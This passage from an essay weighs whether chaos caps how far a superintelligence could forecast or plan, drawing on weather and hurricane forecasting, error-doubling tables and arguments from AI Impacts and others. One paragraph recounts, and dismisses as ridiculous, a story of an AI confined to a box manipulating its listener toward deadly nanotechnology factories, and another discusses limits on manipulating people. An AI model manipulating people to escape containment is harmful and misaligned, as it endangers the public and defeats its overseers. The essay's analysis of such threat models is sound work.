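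But a more intelligent forecaster might narrow the gaps left by missing equations and scarce data, which are separate from chaos. The forecast horizon for weather also doesn't simply carry over to other systems, because errors grow at very different speeds in different chaotic systems. The table's figures for nerve cells and seizures come from AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), and the mantle figure follows from a rough lower bound in its companion page on AI safety arguments.

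| System | Time for a small error to double | Time gained by cutting the initial error a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Connected nerve cells from a guinea pig's brain | 5–10 milliseconds | 0.1–0.2 seconds |
| Human brain during an epileptic seizure | 0.3–0.5 seconds | 6–10 seconds |
| Pinball between three disks | 0.4 bounces | 9 bounces |
| Large-scale weather | About 1.5 days | 30 days at a fixed rate, but only about 5 in simulations |
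| Convection in the Earth's mantle, if chaotic | At least 70,000 years | At least 1.4 million years |
| Orbits of the inner planets | About 3 million years | About 60 million years |

The longest error-doubling time here is about 10¹⁶ times the shortest. The solar system is chaotic in the same technical sense as the weather, yet astronomers can predict the planets' orbits for tens of millions of years. Knowing that a system is chaotic is therefore little help in judging whether it can be predicted far enough ahead for a given plan, unless someone has also measured how fast errors grow.

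Nobody has made that measurement for society, and no result shows that society behaves like the atmosphere. AI Impacts finds that chaotic and orderly behaviour both occur in humans at every scale, from molecules to societies, but says it has little expertise on the largest scale. Its clearest example at that scale is traffic flow. It is cautious about evidence of chaos in financial markets, because chaos in such complicated systems is hard to tell from noise. Amodei suspects that a whole economy is "a bit like a classical chaotic system", but also cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

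A system can be predictable as a whole even when its parts behave chaotically. The paths of the air molecules in a tyre become unpredictable almost instantly, but the tyre's pressure stays steady. Nerve cells can amplify errors within milliseconds, yet people keep appointments they made months earlier. People also correct many small disturbances before these can grow, for example by leaving earlier when a road is closed. AI Impacts argues that where the brain's behaviour is chaotic, even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second. That may well be true, but nobody knows how much of what people do depends on the chaotic part.

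Heninger and Johnson raise a better objection to relying on averages. In some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started. Forecasts of weekly weather work partly because climatology provides a fairly stable baseline. A forecaster of politics in 2050 has no such baseline, so averaging over a longer period may not help.

### Plans that survive poor forecasts

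AI Impacts describes a story sometimes told about superintelligence, in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events that only the AI could foresee, ending in factories for deadly nanotechnology. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous, and it is right about any plan that depends on a long, exact chain of events and can't be adjusted along the way.

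Few effective plans depend on predicting a chaotic system in detail. An airport buys de-icing fluid for the winter without knowing which days will be icy, because it only needs to know roughly how many there will be. AI Impacts similarly concedes that professional pinball players mostly avoid the parts of the board where the ball's motion is chaotic. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to them. The 12-bounce calculation may be a sound guide to predicting a ball among the disks, but it doesn't limit how high a player can score. Steering a system can also replace predicting it, if the corrections arrive before the errors grow too large.

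Persuasion is a similar case. AI Impacts suggests that there may be a fairly low limit on how well anyone can manipulate people, because nobody can simulate a person's brain in enough detail to test which words will work. But it did not compare that limit with how well people already manipulate one another. An advertiser can raise sales without being able to predict what any one customer will do.

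The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give a different reason to expect little from superintelligence over long periods. In AI Impacts' summary, they argue that skill matters more for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, than for long-term ones, where people rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb is also difficult, and that top leaders may be selected partly for other traits, such as charisma. It also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. The Swedish data are weak evidence either way, because they compare people in different jobs, all within the human range of ability.

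Critics of the argument that chaos rules out powerful planning by a superintelligence reply that it would rule out powerful planning by humans too. The argument is that planning requires prediction, chaos is common, and chaotic systems are unpredictable. Yet humans have landed on the Moon and eradicated smallpox in the same chaotic world. To show that a superintelligence would gain little, the argument also needs the premise that people have already found most of the regularities there are to find. The critics say that nobody has shown this and that there is no principled reason to assume it.

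The reply succeeds against the full five-step argument, but it is weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some predictions have a ceiling. It also shows only that nobody knows how much regularity remains, not that a great deal does.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model found clues to a storm's strength that meteorologists had missed in decades of study. If a system as well studied as hurricanes still held a large, unnoticed regularity, less-studied systems probably hold many more. But the same model can't predict where a hurricane will be in two months.

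### What an ideal forecaster could add

We can estimate how much further ahead weather forecasts could reach. By Craig's figures, a forecaster with a perfect model and initial errors a tenth the size of today's would extend the horizon for the large-scale flow in the mid-latitudes from 7 days to 13. Learned models have probably achieved about half a day of that gain already, which leaves five or six days. Zhang and colleagues put the possible gain at up to five days, and Sun and colleagues later repeated that figure. If Vonich and Hakim were right that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days, the gain would be several times larger, but their later work has weakened that case.

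"Marginally further ahead" is therefore a fair description if the goal is to predict next season's weather, but it understates the possible gain, because the forecast horizon could nearly double.

A more intelligent forecaster could achieve some of this without new instruments by improving data assimilation, which Craig expects to add about four days. According to Craig and Selz, a forecast today draws on only the last four or five days of observations, because each round of assimilation dilutes what earlier ones contributed. A perfect model could carry the information forward for 8.5 days, so there is clearly room for improvement.

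If an ideal method used all 800 million observations that ECMWF receives each day, instead of 60 million, and kept using them for twice as long, it would have about 27 times as many observations to work with. By a rough calculation, if their errors were independent, the initial error would fall by about 80%, which would extend forecasts by three and a half days when errors double every day and a half. The real gain would be smaller because many of the unused observations are faulty or repeat information in others, although better weighting could make up some of the difference. Craig's figure of four days is therefore probably optimistic without new instruments.

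Probability forecasts and averages would extend further. If an ideal forecaster delayed the growth of every error by five and a half days, ECMWF's ensemble would show detectable skill for local 500 hPa height until about day 27 instead of day 21, and for eight-day averages until about day 32 instead of day 26. But few users would notice such a small advantage.

At such long range, choosing a better question, such as whether a month will be warm on average rather than whether a single day will be, can help more than improving the forecast. In the earlier example of a region warmed by the ocean, the chance of above-normal warmth was 60% for a single day and 67% for a week. If the ocean stays warm for a month and the month counts as about 13 independent days, the chance that its average temperature is above normal is about 82%. Beyond the range of daily forecasts, even a forecaster who knew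 the ocean's effect exactly could not improve on these odds, because the remaining variation comes from weather that is unpredictable that far ahead.

### What a few extra days are worth

Hurricane forecasts give some idea of the value of added lead time. Zhang and colleagues report that the US National Hurricane Center's storm-track forecasts have gained almost a day of lead time per decade. In the Atlantic, five-day forecasts in 2016 had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts in 1990, an improvement that may have saved billions of dollars. In Penn State's press release, Zhang expected more days of reliable forecasts to bring a "huge economic and social benefit", and the university listed evacuations, energy supply, farming and wildfires among the uses.

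An extra day of warning helps most when it gives people time to finish something they otherwise couldn't. If a city needs three days to evacuate, two days of reliable warning is too little for a full evacuation, but three is enough. A shopkeeper who needs an hour to put up shutters gains nothing from the third day.

The shopkeeper would still benefit from an ideal forecaster, because a longer horizon also means better forecasts at shorter range. If all errors reached their current size five and a half days later, forecasts for day 8 would be about as accurate as current forecasts are for day 2 or 3.

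To see what that accuracy is worth, suppose that when a storm could hit a port, it does so 10% of the time. Protecting the port costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of damage if the storm hits, so protection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a hit exceeds 20%.

| Forecast | Average cost per occasion |
|---|---|
| Climatology: always 10%, so the port never protects itself | $500,000 |
| 40% on a fifth of occasions, 2.5% on the rest | $300,000 |
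| 80% on a tenth of occasions, 2.2% on the rest | $200,000 |
| Perfect | $100,000 |

The 40% warnings are wrong more often than right, but they still achieve half of the possible saving. Increasing their accuracy to 80% saves another $100,000 each time. A perfect forecast would save only $100,000 more, so a forecaster can achieve most of the possible saving while still being uncertain.

In competition, even a small lead can be worth a great deal. A gas trader who learns of a cold spell one day before everyone else can buy before the price rises. This advantage depends on being ahead of rivals rather than on how far ahead anyone can forecast, so it disappears if they get the same forecast. An extra day to evacuate, however, helps a city even if everyone has the same forecast.
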